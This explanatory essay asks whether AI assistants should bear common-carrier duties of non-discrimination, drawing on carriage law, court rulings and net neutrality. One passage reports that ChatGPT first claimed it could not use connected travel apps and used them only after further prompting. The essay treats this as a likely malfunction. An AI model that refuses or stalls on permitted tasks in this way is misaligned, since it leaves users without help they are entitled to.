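# Should AI assistants be bound by common-carrier duties of non-discrimination?

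## What AI assistants decide for their users

An AI assistant is a service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions in ordinary language and can act for its user through other services. A common carrier is a business, such as a railway or a telephone company, that must by law serve anyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A similar duty on AI assistants, or on the companies that control access to them, would require them to treat similarly situated parties alike unless a legitimate reason justifies the difference. The main argument for such a duty is that a large part of the public now reaches the web through a handful of companies, which could favour their own products or paying partners without users noticing. The main argument against it is that an assistant has to select and judge to answer at all, so a rule of equal treatment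 would either be unworkable or amount to state control over what the assistant's maker publishes.

The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than a billion monthly users for the Gemini app; Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, gives 650 million for the year before. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a person who opens an app once a month is in Alphabet's total but may well be missing from OpenAI's. Alphabet's number also covers only the app, so it excludes people who read AI answers only on Google's search pages.

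AI assistants' shares of use change quickly. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of the requests Americans typed into seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore disclosed no panel sizes or margins of error. If these estimates are right, ChatGPT does not look entrenched, although Google, which gained most of the share ChatGPT lost, also makes the Chrome browser and the Android phone system.

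*Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, cites an analysis of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations by researchers at OpenAI. About three quarters of the conversations concerned practical advice, searches for information, or writing and editing, and by June 2025 nearly 73% were unrelated to work. In an Ipsos survey that Arcep also cites, 48% of a French panel said they had used generative AI to search the web in 2024. Getting news is still a minority use of assistants.

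### One request, from button to booking

Suppose a traveller picks up her phone and says: find me a hotel in Lyon and tell me about the strike.

A user probably doesn't choose an assistant each time she uses one. A side button, wake word or search box opens one particular service before she can compare it with others, as Anita Srinivasan points out on the blog of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. An assistant has default placement when it opens without the user having picked one. Arcep lists places where companies have built in their assistants: Microsoft has put Copilot in Windows and the Edge browser, Google has put Gemini in its own products, and Meta has added its assistant to WhatsApp and Messenger. The user can usually reach another assistant with some effort. For instance, she must install an extension before ChatGPT will answer what she types into Chrome's address bar, according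 to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*.

The assistant next decides whether to search the web. It runs on a foundation model, a very large statistical model that has learned the regularities of language from text, mostly collected from the web, and that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. From training alone, such a model could name some hotels in Lyon and say a good deal about French strikes in general, but it has no information about this week's strikes. ChatGPT may therefore start a web search by itself when a question "would benefit from current information", and the user can also turn on search manually. If no search happens, the hotel names come from the model's training, and the user may have no page to check and no website may receive a visit.

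If it does search, it writes its own queries instead of using her words. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically rewrites a request into one or more targeted queries, sends these to outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the first results. It can also use the user's approximate location and, if the memory feature is on, things the user has said before. If someone once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a question about nearby restaurants may become a search for good vegan restaurants there. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step, called "query fan-out", in which the model produces several related searches at once. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become searches for herbicides, chemical-free weed removal and weed prevention. For Lyon, the assistant might search for "hotels near Part-Dieu station" and "rail strike dates". Its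 first query would steer the results towards the business district, and its second towards trains, even though the metro may be what stops.

Then the assistant fetches pages, and the model uses their text to write its reply instead of relying on training alone. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Source selection is the choice of which pages, databases or services an answer draws on. Google's AI features use the same index and core ranking systems as ordinary Google Search. To be eligible, a page must be in that index and able to appear in Search with a text snippet, and the site's owner must not have opted out of the AI features. OpenAI asks sites to let its crawler in, but says that it ranks results by "multiple factors" and that "Placement is not guaranteed."

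The model writes one reply from these pages. Lyon has far more hotels than a reply can hold, so the traveller may read about four, with one listed first and described more warmly than the rest. She also gets a paragraph on the strike, which may include both the union's grievance and the rail operator's statement, or only one of them. Answer ranking is the order and prominence that an assistant gives to options, products or views. The reply may include citations that she can open, though OpenAI warns that both results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Arcep observes that assistants generally show few sources per answer, and that a finished summary tends to discourage people from visiting the originals.

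Last, the assistant may act for the user, for example by booking a hotel. Byers (2026), in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, announced for Google that users of AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, could now book hotels inside it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout*, the user describes the trip and gets a visual list of options with guest reviews. A "Continue on Google" button appears only beside hotels and booking sites that have integrated their systems with Google's. It leads to the room type, the cancellation terms and payment through Google Pay, while the hotel or booking site remains the legal seller and handles complaints. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, names Choice, Hilton, IHG, Marriott and Wyndham among the partners, and PhocusWire, which covers the travel industry, adds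 Booking.com and Expedia. A family-run hotel would presumably need one of the booking sites to get the button. At launch Google offered the feature only in the United States and in English. By November, ordinary hotel listings in Search had begun to lead to the same checkout, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book*.

ChatGPT can help users reserve a restaurant table through OpenTable, Resy or Yelp, and they can complete some of those bookings inside the conversation. Radisson and Motel 6 launched apps in ChatGPT in July 2026 that help users find a room, but users must pay elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment*).

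### Who gains and who loses

Whoever holds the default position receives the user's request and controls every later step, while rivals must persuade people to go looking for them. Users benefit from a default too, because their phone works when they press the button, and few would want a phone with no default. So the argument is mostly about who sets the default and how easily the user can change it. In 2025, as Srinivasan recounts, the judge in *United States v. Google* restricted exclusive default contracts for Google's search engine, its browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. The ruling did not address how an assistant builds its answers.

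Publishers have the most at stake in how an assistant selects its sources. A Lyon newspaper paid a reporter to find out which trains will run on Thursday. If the assistant passes that information on to a traveller, the traveller has little reason to open the article. If it uses another paper's report, the Lyon paper does not even get a citation. In June 2026 Google began testing a control, described in its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that lets owners keep their sites out of its AI answers. Google promises not to penalise those sites in the rest of Search. But a site that opts out also gets no visits from the AI answers, and that loss grows as more readers stop at the answer.

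Answer ranking matters most to sellers. A hotel that would have come fifth gets nothing from a reply that names four. Schaal (2026), in *OTAs Are Betting on Traveler Trust*, describes online travel agencies competing to become the one that AI models favour, and reports that Trip.com's executive chairman has taken up the problem of winning AI platforms' trust as well as travellers'. A ranking can save the user an evening of comparing rooms, but she loses if it reflects a commission she does not know about.

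Arcep warns that commercial partnerships "could" steer an assistant's selection. The warning is about incentives and is not evidence that any company has done this. The incentives do exist. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has described the company's approach to AI in Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization", though Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 did not mention advertising in the Gemini app.

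An assistant may also fail to use a service because of a malfunction rather than favouritism. In Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), reporters connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT and asked for travel help. ChatGPT at first replied that it could not use the apps, and used each one only after further prompting. Claude used its travel connections with little trouble. Skift presents this as a snapshot, and ChatGPT's behaviour looks more like a malfunction than a policy, since OpenAI has no evident reason to sideline apps it has admitted to its own directory. Either could lose Booking.com a customer, so a non-discrimination duty would need some way to distinguish them.

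### A line, a list and an answer

A telephone company connects the number the caller dials. Someone phoning a hotel has already chosen it by then, and the company adds nothing to the conversation. Equal treatment is easy to define here. The company must put every call through at the same quality and on the same terms.

A search engine has to rank its results because one of them must come first, but users can still see the list. A traveller can scroll down to the ninth hotel, open several in separate tabs, and notice that two newspapers disagree about a strike. The US Federal Trade Commission examined closely how Google ordered its results and closed the case in 2013. It found no violation in the ranking and declined to impose a general duty of neutrality on search.

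When an assistant gives a single written answer, users don't see most of what the system found. Arcep's chairwoman, Laure de La Raudière, compares the assistant to a newsagent who not only sells papers but also summarises them for his customer and offers to order her train tickets and dinner. The customer has no way of knowing what contracts he has signed. Arcep regards assistants as gateways, following internet providers and then search engines, operating systems and app stores, and wants the principle of openness to extend to all of them.

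The comparison between AI assistants and common carriers holds for the power involved but is weaker on the remedy. An internet provider can usually carry one hotel's website without shutting out another's, whereas a two-hundred-word reply leaves out nearly everything, however fairly the assistant is designed. Supporters of a non-discrimination duty argue from the assistant's power to steer users, which is greater than a telephone company's. Opponents reply that writing an answer also takes more judgement than connecting a call.

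### Duties owed to assistants and duties owed by them

People use the word "neutrality" for two sorts of obligation, which bind different companies and protect different people.

A duty owed to competing assistants and their developers would bind the companies that control access, whether they make phones, browsers or messaging apps or supply the foundation models that other firms rent to build their own assistants. The duty would cover default placement. Srinivasan would let users choose which assistant the button opens. She would also give assistant makers paid access to large search indexes on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

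A duty owed by assistants would bind the assistant's provider, for the benefit of publishers, sellers and users. Source selection and answer ranking fall under this kind of duty. Srinivasan supports what she calls "assistant neutrality", but she is much more cautious here. She asks that an assistant disclose the sources it relied on, with links where feasible, and expressly declines to prescribe how results should be ranked or laid out.

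Her caution follows from what a regulator would need to know to enforce each duty. It can check whether a phone's button opens a rival's app without forming any view on hotels or strikes. To check whether an assistant treated two hotels fairly, it needs some idea of which suited the traveller better, and to check two accounts of a strike, some idea of which deserved more space. Someone can therefore consistently support a duty to open rivals' apps and reject a duty of equal treatment in an assistant's answers.

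The same company may also owe more than one duty, or owe some and be owed others. If the traveller's phone runs Android and Gemini opens, Google may supply the button, the assistant, the index behind the answer and the checkout. It could then owe one duty to rival assistants and another to the hotels of Lyon. OpenAI would be claiming access to the button on that phone, but it would owe duties of its own to the publishers and sellers that appear in ChatGPT and, because it also rents out its models, to the developers who build competing assistants on them.

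## Common carriage and whether an assistant is a carrier

Under the traditional rule, a common carrier had four duties. It had to serve anyone who asked and could pay, unless it had no room or had some other good reason to refuse. It had to charge reasonable prices. It could not discriminate unjustly between customers. And it had to pay for goods lost in its care, even if it had been careful, with narrow exceptions such as acts of God.

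The duty not to discriminate has always allowed some differences in treatment. A railway may charge less per ton for a full wagon than for a single crate, because the crate costs more to handle, but it may not charge one farmer less than another for the same full wagon on the same track just because he is a friend. The duty to answer for the goods rarely comes up in arguments about the internet, but it matters for a business that writes what it delivers.

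### From the ferry to the telephone

The first reported case concerned a ferryman in 1348, according to the Ohio Court of Appeals ruling on Google Search, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026). The ferryman had overloaded his boat on the Humber and a customer's mare had drowned, so the dispute was about the loss of goods rather than a refusal to carry them. By the seventeenth century, innkeepers, farriers and carriers all had obligations of this kind. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the abuse behind the duty to serve in Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024). A ferry operator could turn away a farmer's crop on the orders of a local lord who had his own crop to sell. This is now called self-preferencing, which means favouring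 one's own product, or an affiliate's, over a rival's for reasons other than merit.

In the leading American case, *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), Chicago warehouse owners argued that Illinois had deprived them of property without due process by capping the price of storing grain. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. Because the Court was upholding a statute, it did not decide whether judges could impose such control where no legislature had acted. That question became important in the Ohio case nearly 150 years later.

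After *Munn*, Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act (1887), which required railways to charge just and reasonable rates and banned undue preference among their customers. Congress had already helped pay for the first telegraph line across the continent through the Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860, which required the operator to send messages impartially and in the order they arrived.

A rule about the order in which messages are sent does not regulate their price. In the decades after the Civil War, Western Union owned most of the country's telegraph lines and gave the Associated Press, a cooperative of newspapers, better rates than outsiders could get. In return, the Associated Press kept its business away from competing telegraph companies. Western Union could favour one news service this way without blocking anyone's dispatches. A newspaper outside the cooperative paid more for news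 from far away, and a new wire service began with higher costs on every story it sent.

Congress brought interstate telegraph and telephone companies under the railway statute in 1910 and gave them their own law, the Communications Act, in 1934. Section 201 of that Act requires carriers to provide service on reasonable request and bans unjust or unreasonable charges and practices. Section 202 bans unjust or unreasonable discrimination and undue preference for any person, class of persons or locality, so a carrier that gave one news agency a discount would have to justify it.

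### Testing an assistant against the grounds

Congress never clearly defined who is a common carrier. The Communications Act of 1934 describes one as a person "engaged as a common carrier for hire", a definition that Yoo (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, calls "hopelessly circular". Judges have therefore gone back to the older reasons for treating a business as a common carrier. There are at least five, and lawyers disagree about which count.

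The most widely supported ground for treating a business as a common carrier is that it holds itself out to the public, offering to serve everyone without bargaining case by case. Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks this is the only valid ground. AI assistants partly meet this test, since most people can open an account on standard terms and at published prices. Assistants refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon, but a railway, which is a common carrier, may also refuse unstable explosives. Assistants fit the test less well because they have to interpret each request before deciding whether and how to help.

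Two federal appeals courts disagreed in 2022 about similar conduct by social media companies. The Eleventh Circuit held that platforms, unlike carriers, make "individualized" decisions about what to publish. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit later disagreed, reasoning that a platform serves all comers if it applies the same terms to every user. An assistant might pass Oldham's test, but it would fail the Eleventh Circuit's because it makes a new decision about content in every reply.

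Even on Oldham's view, the public to which an assistant holds itself out is its users. A carrier owes its duties to the customer who hands over the goods. A family-run hotel in Lyon is not in that position, because it handed nothing to the assistant, which found its web page. OpenAI does not guarantee any website a place in ChatGPT's results, which is close to the opposite of an innkeeper's offer to take all travelers.

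*Uncommon Carriage* (Reid 2024) argues that the idea of holding out is circular. A company that starts to discriminate no longer offers to serve everyone, so it is no longer a common carrier, and the ban on discrimination no longer applies to it. Reid concedes that customers can keep some companies offering to serve everyone. No internet provider had been willing to say publicly that it wanted to sell access to only some websites, presumably because its subscribers expect to reach all of them. Companies that offer assistants face little of this pressure, since people use assistants partly to select for them.

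A second ground is indifference to what the business carries. Lawyers still use the NARUC test, which comes from two cases that the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners brought and the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1976. Under this test, a carrier must hold itself out as serving all potential users, and those users must be able to send messages "of their own design and choosing". Congress similarly defines telecommunications as transmission, between points the user specifies, of information the user chooses, "without change in the form or content".

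An assistant fails this test at almost every step. The traveller types a question, the assistant rewrites it before searching, and she gets back an answer that neither she nor any hotel wrote. The assistant comes closest to carriage at the end, when it sends her name, dates and payment to a hotel she has picked. If it altered those details or sent the booking elsewhere, it would be failing at something very like a carrier's job.

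People usually cite *Munn*, where the Court spoke of businesses "affected with a public interest", to argue that carrier duties should follow from necessity to commerce. More than a billion people use assistants, and some businesses would already suffer if they disappeared from them. But a traveller can still find a hotel with an ordinary search engine or telephone it directly. The larger problem is that too many businesses are necessary. As Yoo recounts, the Supreme Court observed in 1932 that food, clothing and housing are indispensable too, and two years later it abandoned "affected with a public interest" as a constitutional test because there is no closed class of such businesses. Since necessity applies equally to bakers, it can't explain why an assistant should have a telephone company's duties.

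Historically, a business did not need market power to be a common carrier, though market power seems a more promising test because customers with no alternative need more protection. Inns and taxis had competitors but were still common carriers or had similar duties. Yoo traces the claim that monopoly defines a carrier to a 1904 article by the legal scholar Bruce Wyman, whose contemporaries promptly disputed it. Reid adds that many dominant companies, including pharmacies, eyeglass sellers and candymakers, have never been carriers. Market power therefore does not identify who is a carrier under existing law, but it may still be a good reason for a legislature to create new duties. Reid quotes an earlier article in which Yoo wrote that natural monopoly "may well represent the most coherent theoretical justification" for carriage rules.

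Assistants do not look like natural monopolies at present. Their shares of use shift quickly, and a user can keep several on one phone. Assistants also don't control a physical connection. When the Supreme Court considered in 1994 whether Congress could make cable companies carry local television stations, it stressed that each company controlled the only cable into a subscriber's home. A phone maker that decides which assistant a button opens comes closer to having that kind of control than the assistant does. That could change if one assistant held years of a user's history that she could not take elsewhere, but showing this would require evidence about how readily users switch, not just a count of users.

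The remaining ground is a bargain in which the state grants a privilege and the company serves the public in return. Railways got the power to take land, and some utilities got exclusive franchises. Yoo doubts that this was ever the basis of the doctrine, since the warehouse firm in *Munn* did not operate under a state charter. He also argues that a government has to state the terms when it grants the benefit, not years later.

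Assistant makers have received no comparable franchise. Supporters of carriage duties for social media point instead to Section 230, the 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That argument is weaker for assistants than for social media, because the law covers information that someone else provided and may well not cover a sentence written by the company's own model.

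An assistant's maker is more exposed to liability for content than a telephone company, which generally does not have to answer for a slander spoken over its lines because it neither chose nor wrote the words. That immunity goes with the company's neutrality about content. Similarly, Reid reports a judge's suggestion that an internet provider that began to curate the web for its subscribers would forfeit a copyright protection meant for neutral providers. If an assistant wrongly tells a traveller that a hotel has bedbugs, the hotel will seek redress from the assistant's maker. A law that made the assistant pass on every hotel's own description would therefore impose a carrier's duty without granting a carrier's immunity. Legislators could add the immunity, but a traveller who relied on a false answer might then have no one to sue except the hotel.

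### Justice Thomas and the suit against Google

Much of the present interest in common-carrier duties for internet companies comes from a nonbinding concurrence that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in April 2021. The case, *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, concerned whether Donald Trump could block critics from his Twitter account while he was president. The Supreme Court treated it as moot because he had left office. Thomas agreed, but noted that Trump had blocked several people, whereas Twitter had removed Trump from the service altogether. *Justice Thomas suggests social media platforms qualify as ‘common carriers’*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that Thomas offered two models for such companies. They could be regulated as common carriers, like the telephone system, or as places of public accommodation, like a shop or a cinema.

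Thomas relied on several of the grounds above, including market power and "special government favors", but dismissed public interest as "hardly helpful" because it describes most things. He did not claim to have settled the matter. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, Eugene Volokh, a law professor sympathetic to some carriage duties, did not read him as arguing that platforms are already carriers under existing law.

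The opinion was still influential. Reid traces the argument from an article by the law professor Adam Candeub, which Thomas cited repeatedly, to a Texas legislator who cited Thomas when debate opened on a bill to stop large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. Oldham then used the common-carriage argument in upholding the Texas law. The other two judges on his panel did not join that part of his opinion, one because he thought it unnecessary and the other because he disagreed with it.

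Two months after Thomas wrote, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier. He objected to Google favoring its own products in search results. According to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*, he cited a study in which about 65% of Google searches ended without a click to another company. Google answered that many people only want a currency conversion or a weather forecast. The judge let the claim go forward in 2022 but ruled for Google without a trial in August 2025, reasoning that Google makes a new page for each user and does not transport anything for anyone. Yost appealed, arguing that information is a good that a company can transport (Perlman, 2025, *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case*).

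On June 8, 2026, the Ohio Court of Appeals rejected that argument too. Ohio's common-law test is whether a company transports people or other people's property, and whether it offers to serve the public without distinction. Judge Andrew King wrote that even if Google had some duty to transmit a user's query fairly, Ohio was complaining about the results page, which Google assembles itself. He called this work "curation and synthesis, not carriage," and wrote that traditional carriers "do not create the cargo they transport."

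This reasoning applies more strongly to assistants. If a list of links is Google's own product, it is hard to see four paragraphs about hotels written by Gemini as someone else's property that Google is merely carrying.

King's other main reason applies less well to assistants. He wrote that carriage law has mostly been about prices, and that since users pay nothing for Google Search, there is no rate for a court to review. Many people pay a monthly subscription for an assistant, so a court could compare what two subscribers pay and what they get, much as it might with two telephone customers. That would help a customer who had to pay more for the same service, but not the hotel that did not appear in the answer, which is the sort of harm Ohio's case was about.

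Yost had also pointed to Google's dominance. The court agreed that Google has enormous influence, but held that *Munn* gives legislatures the power to act and does not free judges from the two-part test. The ruling concerns one state's common law, so it does not bind courts elsewhere, but they have been reaching similar results. A federal court in Virginia rejected a common-carrier claim against Google Search in February 2026. In January, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the Republican National Committee, which complained that Gmail sent its fundraising emails to spam folders. The judges held that Gmail is not a common carrier under California law because the relation between Google and a sender is "an imperfect fit for the traditional carrier-passenger framework", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Win in RNC’s Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026). The claim failed even though Gmail,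 which delivers messages that other people wrote to addresses they chose, resembles a telephone company far more than any assistant does.

In his blog post *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026), Eric Goldman, a law professor who regards the common-carrier theory as a passing fad, jokes that AI outputs may bring a second round of lawsuits. On the reasoning so far, plaintiffs who relied on common law alone would probably lose those too.

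### Imposing the duty by statute

Supporters reasonably reply that a legislature does not need to find that a company is already a carrier. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, observes that a law could require a company to act as one. American history largely supports him. Reid shows that Congress has usually named carriers industry by industry, including railways in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. It did not require proof that oil pipelines were descended from older carriers, such as medieval ferries, before including them.

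In *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh asks whether the law may treat platforms like carriers when they host what users post. He doesn't claim that they are carriers under existing law. He starts with UPS and FedEx, which can't refuse to deliver a publication because they dislike its ideas. In 2012, however, he co-wrote a paper, commissioned by Google, arguing that a search engine has a constitutional right to choose its results. The two positions are compatible because hosting a post is different from recommending a page. But they leave little room for carriage duties in an assistant's answers, which are recommendations or close to it. Volokh's parcel analogy would fit ChatGPT's directory of outside apps better than the text ChatGPT writes.

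Yoo accepts that a legislature can call a company a "carrier" but denies that the label accomplishes anything. Florida and Texas both declared that social media companies are carriers or resemble them, but neither imposed the ordinary duty not to discriminate. Instead, both wrote new rules against "censoring" users, and Florida also regulated "deplatforming" and "shadow banning". Yoo suspects that lawmakers wanted to argue that the new rules must be constitutional because they are like the old carriage rules, which are constitutional. He rejects that comparison and adds that the Supreme Court has never directly decided how free speech rights apply to common carriers.

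Reid is sceptical for a related reason. He argues that the phrase "common carriage" conflates three questions: which companies to cover, what rules to impose on them, and what limits free speech places on those rules. Calling a company a carrier settles only the first question, and is "little more than a declaration of an intent to regulate".

Yoo and Reid seem right that calling an assistant a carrier does not justify a duty, but by the same reasoning, showing that it is not a carrier does not rule one out. Legislators could also adopt one of the old duties without the others. They might forbid an assistant's maker to refuse paying customers arbitrarily, which is roughly the innkeeper's duty and would require no view about hotels or news. They might also forbid the kind of exclusive arrangement that Western Union had with the Associated Press. Either rule would need its own evidence of harm,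 and neither would require an assistant to give all the hotels in Lyon equal space.

The Ohio judges left some room for this, writing that concerns about Google's power might support "narrowly tailored legislation designed to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms". Eric Goldman's blog reads the same opinion as a reason for legislators to hold back, because the judges also warned that carrier status for search would itself trigger scrutiny under the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. That warning was about forcing Google to carry, rank or display material it would rather leave out. A rule about who may open an account, and at what price, would raise much less of a First Amendment problem.

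## Net neutrality and why it stopped at the network

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers must treat traffic equally, whatever its source, destination or content. It is the best-known modern rule derived from the common carrier's duty not to discriminate, and people who want such a duty for AI assistants often begin their argument with it. The law professor Tim Wu argued for the idea and gave it its name in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003).

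### Wu's argument about applications

Wu described the internet as a platform on which email, the web, games and programs nobody had yet written compete for users. He thought the network should not favour any of them, because nobody could predict which would turn out best, least of all a company used to its current way of doing business. He worried about the company that owns the last stretch of wire into the home. Every application has to pass over that wire, so its owner can ban an application or charge extra for it.

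His evidence was a survey of the terms that ten cable operators and six companies selling broadband over telephone lines set for their American customers in 2002. All ten cable operators banned commercial use of a home connection, and nearly all banned running a server, which ruled out hosting a website or a game at home. AT&T Broadband described connecting more computers than the account covered as "theft of service". When a Comcast customer complained about its ban on virtual private networks, the encrypted links people use to reach their employer's systems from home, Comcast suggested a professional package at $95 a month, in effect charging extra for one kind of application.

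A ban on an application makes a connection less valuable to the operator's customers, so it is not obvious why an operator would want one. Other scholars had argued that even a monopolist gains from a healthy market in applications for its network. Wu replied that the operator bears only part of the loss. If it banned chat programs as a waste of time, it might notice the loss to its customers, but it would be less likely to notice the loss to developers whose programs depended on chat, or to people who would have met through it.

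The survey supports a narrower worry than the one people now associate with net neutrality. Wu concluded that operators were often trying to save capacity or charge business customers more, which he considered legitimate aims pursued by bad means. He did not find a broad effort to cripple rivals. Cable companies had not barred streaming video, for instance, although it could compete with their television business. Comcast and Cox dropped their bans on virtual private networks while the US regulator, the FCC, was looking into the matter. Wu took this as a sign that the threat of regulation can be useful by itself.

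His proposed rule would let operators "police what they own". An operator worried about online games could limit how much capacity each customer used, or charge more for a faster connection, but it could not block the games or sell permission to play them. The rule would probably have allowed the networks of the time to keep giving customers up to twelve times as much capacity for downloading as for uploading. This large bias held back anyone who wanted to publish from home, but it did not single out any application.

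Wu also called neutrality "finicky", because it depends on what one chooses to be neutral among. The internet's basic protocol treats all data alike, so it suits email better than telephone calls, which a short delay can ruin. Assistants would immediately raise the same difficulty. An assistant that treated all booking sites equally might still treat hotels unequally, if some hotels appear on five sites and others on one.

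### What the rules forbid and allow

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* has applied since 2016. Its central provision, Article 3 on open internet access, gives users the right to reach and distribute the content and services of their choice, and to use their own equipment. Internet providers may sell different speeds and data allowances, but their contracts and commercial practices "shall not limit the exercise of the rights". Regulators have had to work out how this applies to zero-rating, the practice of not counting selected apps or sites against a customer's data allowance.

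As quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the article's third paragraph requires providers to treat all traffic equally, "without discrimination, restriction or interference", whoever sends or receives it and whatever it contains. A French mobile company may not block a hotel's website or slow it down (throttling). It also may not take money to carry Booking.com's pages ahead of everyone else's (paid priority), because there can be no prioritisation within the internet access service, as the European Commission's *Open internet* explains.

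The regulation still allows reasonable traffic management. A provider may handle video calls differently from email, because calls suffer more from delay, but it must treat equivalent traffic equally and may not act for commercial reasons. It doesn't need to monitor what the traffic contains. A provider may block or slow particular traffic only to obey the law, protect the network's security, or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion.

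Providers may also sell specialised services, such as some machine-to-machine communications, that need a quality ordinary internet access can't guarantee and so run separately from it. The special treatment must be technically necessary, the network must have spare capacity, and the service must not be a substitute for internet access or make it worse for other users.

The regulation's preamble adds a general principle of European law that comparable situations should not be treated differently, nor different situations alike, without an objective justification. Engineers can judge which internet traffic is comparable by measuring delay, lost packets and bandwidth, but nobody has a similar measure for comparing two accounts of a rail strike.

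US net neutrality rules have changed with the administration. In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which brought internet providers under the carrier provisions of the Communications Act. It also banned blocking, throttling and paid priority. A new majority on the commission repealed those rules in December 2017. Another restored them in April 2024, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025. The judges held that broadband is an "information service" under the Act, so the FCC may not regulate it as a carrier. They did not have to defer to the agency's contrary reading, because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in 2024. The ruling left the country without federal net neutrality rules, though California and some other states have their own.

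The Act defines an information service as a capability for, among other things, generating, transforming and retrieving information. That definition could also describe ChatGPT. If the FCC cannot treat even a broadband connection as common carriage, it has no plausible way to treat an assistant that way.

### Why search engines and apps stayed outside

The European and American rules bind only the company that supplies the connection. Neither set covered search engines or app stores, although Google and Apple were already very powerful in 2015. Wu's reasoning does not explain this limit, because he wrote that the challenge of keeping competition fair on a network was "no different" in an operating system or even a shop.

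Net neutrality stopped at the network partly because engineers built the internet in layers. Routers in the lower layers read the address on each packet of data and pass it on, while search engines and shops run on computers at the edge of the network. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, net neutrality aims to keep the market for connections "essentially separate from the content market". If the connection is neutral, anyone can launch a rival search engine without asking permission, so lawmakers could hope that competition would keep the companies running such services in check. AI assistants benefit from net neutrality today, since a European internet provider may not slow ChatGPT down to help its own assistant, or sell Gemini a faster lane.

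Switching between online services also used to look much easier than switching broadband providers. A household might have only one or two broadband companies to choose from, and changing meant a new contract and perhaps a visit from an engineer, whereas changing search engine meant typing a different address. This reason for stopping at the network has weakened, because phone makers and browser companies now decide which service most people see first. It also applies more to users than to businesses. If Gemini leaves a hotel out of its answer to a traveller, the hotel can't reach her by signing up with another assistant, just as a website can reach a broadband customer only through her provider. The traveller can open a second assistant herself, but she has little reason to if she doesn't know that anything is missing.

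The most important difference is that routing requires no judgement about content, while search does. A router can deliver every packet it has room for without examining its contents. A search engine that treated all pages equally would be useless, and so would an assistant that did the same. A regulator can therefore require an internet provider to ignore content, but can't sensibly require this of an assistant.

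Wu wanted to stop platform owners from deciding which products succeed on their platforms, and that aim applies fairly easily to assistants. His rule does not, because it relied on letting operators manage capacity while forbidding them to look at whose traffic they were carrying.

### Arcep's argument for covering every gateway

Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, has enforced the European rules in France since 2016 and has argued since 2018 that openness should not end at the network. In its January 2026 report on generative AI, it calls for "a systemic requirement for openness" at every point of access. An internet provider could comply fully with Article 3 while an assistant used over its connection showed the traveller four hotels chosen for their commissions.

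Arcep argues, mainly on policy grounds, that the principles of the open internet should apply to AI assistants because assistants are gateways to the internet and gateways can narrow what people find. It also finds support in the broad wording of the users' rights in Article 3. That legal basis is thin, since the article protects what people do "via their internet access service" and puts duties only on the providers of that service. Arcep accepts that the existing obligations stop there.

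Before Arcep called assistants gateways, BEREC (2024), the joint body of Europe's national telecoms regulators, had described AI built into services and devices as "a new gateway to the internet". The description is fair if a gateway is a route that very many people take. But an internet provider is a gateway in a stronger sense, because its customers cannot get online without it or a competitor, whereas they can reach a hotel's website without an assistant. Arcep writes cautiously of gateways that AI "could one day lock up", and says AI companies' choices would matter more if the market became concentrated. It also observes that some companies supply both an assistant and the operating system or search engine on which other assistants depend. Those companies already come close to being gateways in the stronger sense.

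A gateway can also plausibly narrow choice, since an assistant shows few sources and its maker seldom documents how they are selected. Arcep has not established how much narrowing occurs in practice, compared with what people used before. It tested three services and found their citations concentrated on relatively few websites, but it did not run the same analysis on search engines, so it says it cannot tell whether assistants make matters better or worse. It also grants that some concentration may simply reflect quality, and that a plain answer can help people who struggle with ordinary search.

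Narrowing people's choices isn't enough to justify regulation. A guidebook to Lyon leaves out most of the city's hotels, and people buy it for that reason. Arcep says its target is "unjustified lock-in by essential intermediaries", which doesn't describe a guidebook. This limit is sensible, but it means a company's being a gateway isn't sufficient for the argument to apply. The argument also depends on whether users can leave, whether rivals can enter the market, and whether anyone can see why a hotel was left out. It is therefore strongest against a company that controls the phone or the search index as well as the assistant, and weaker against an independent assistant that users can easily replace.

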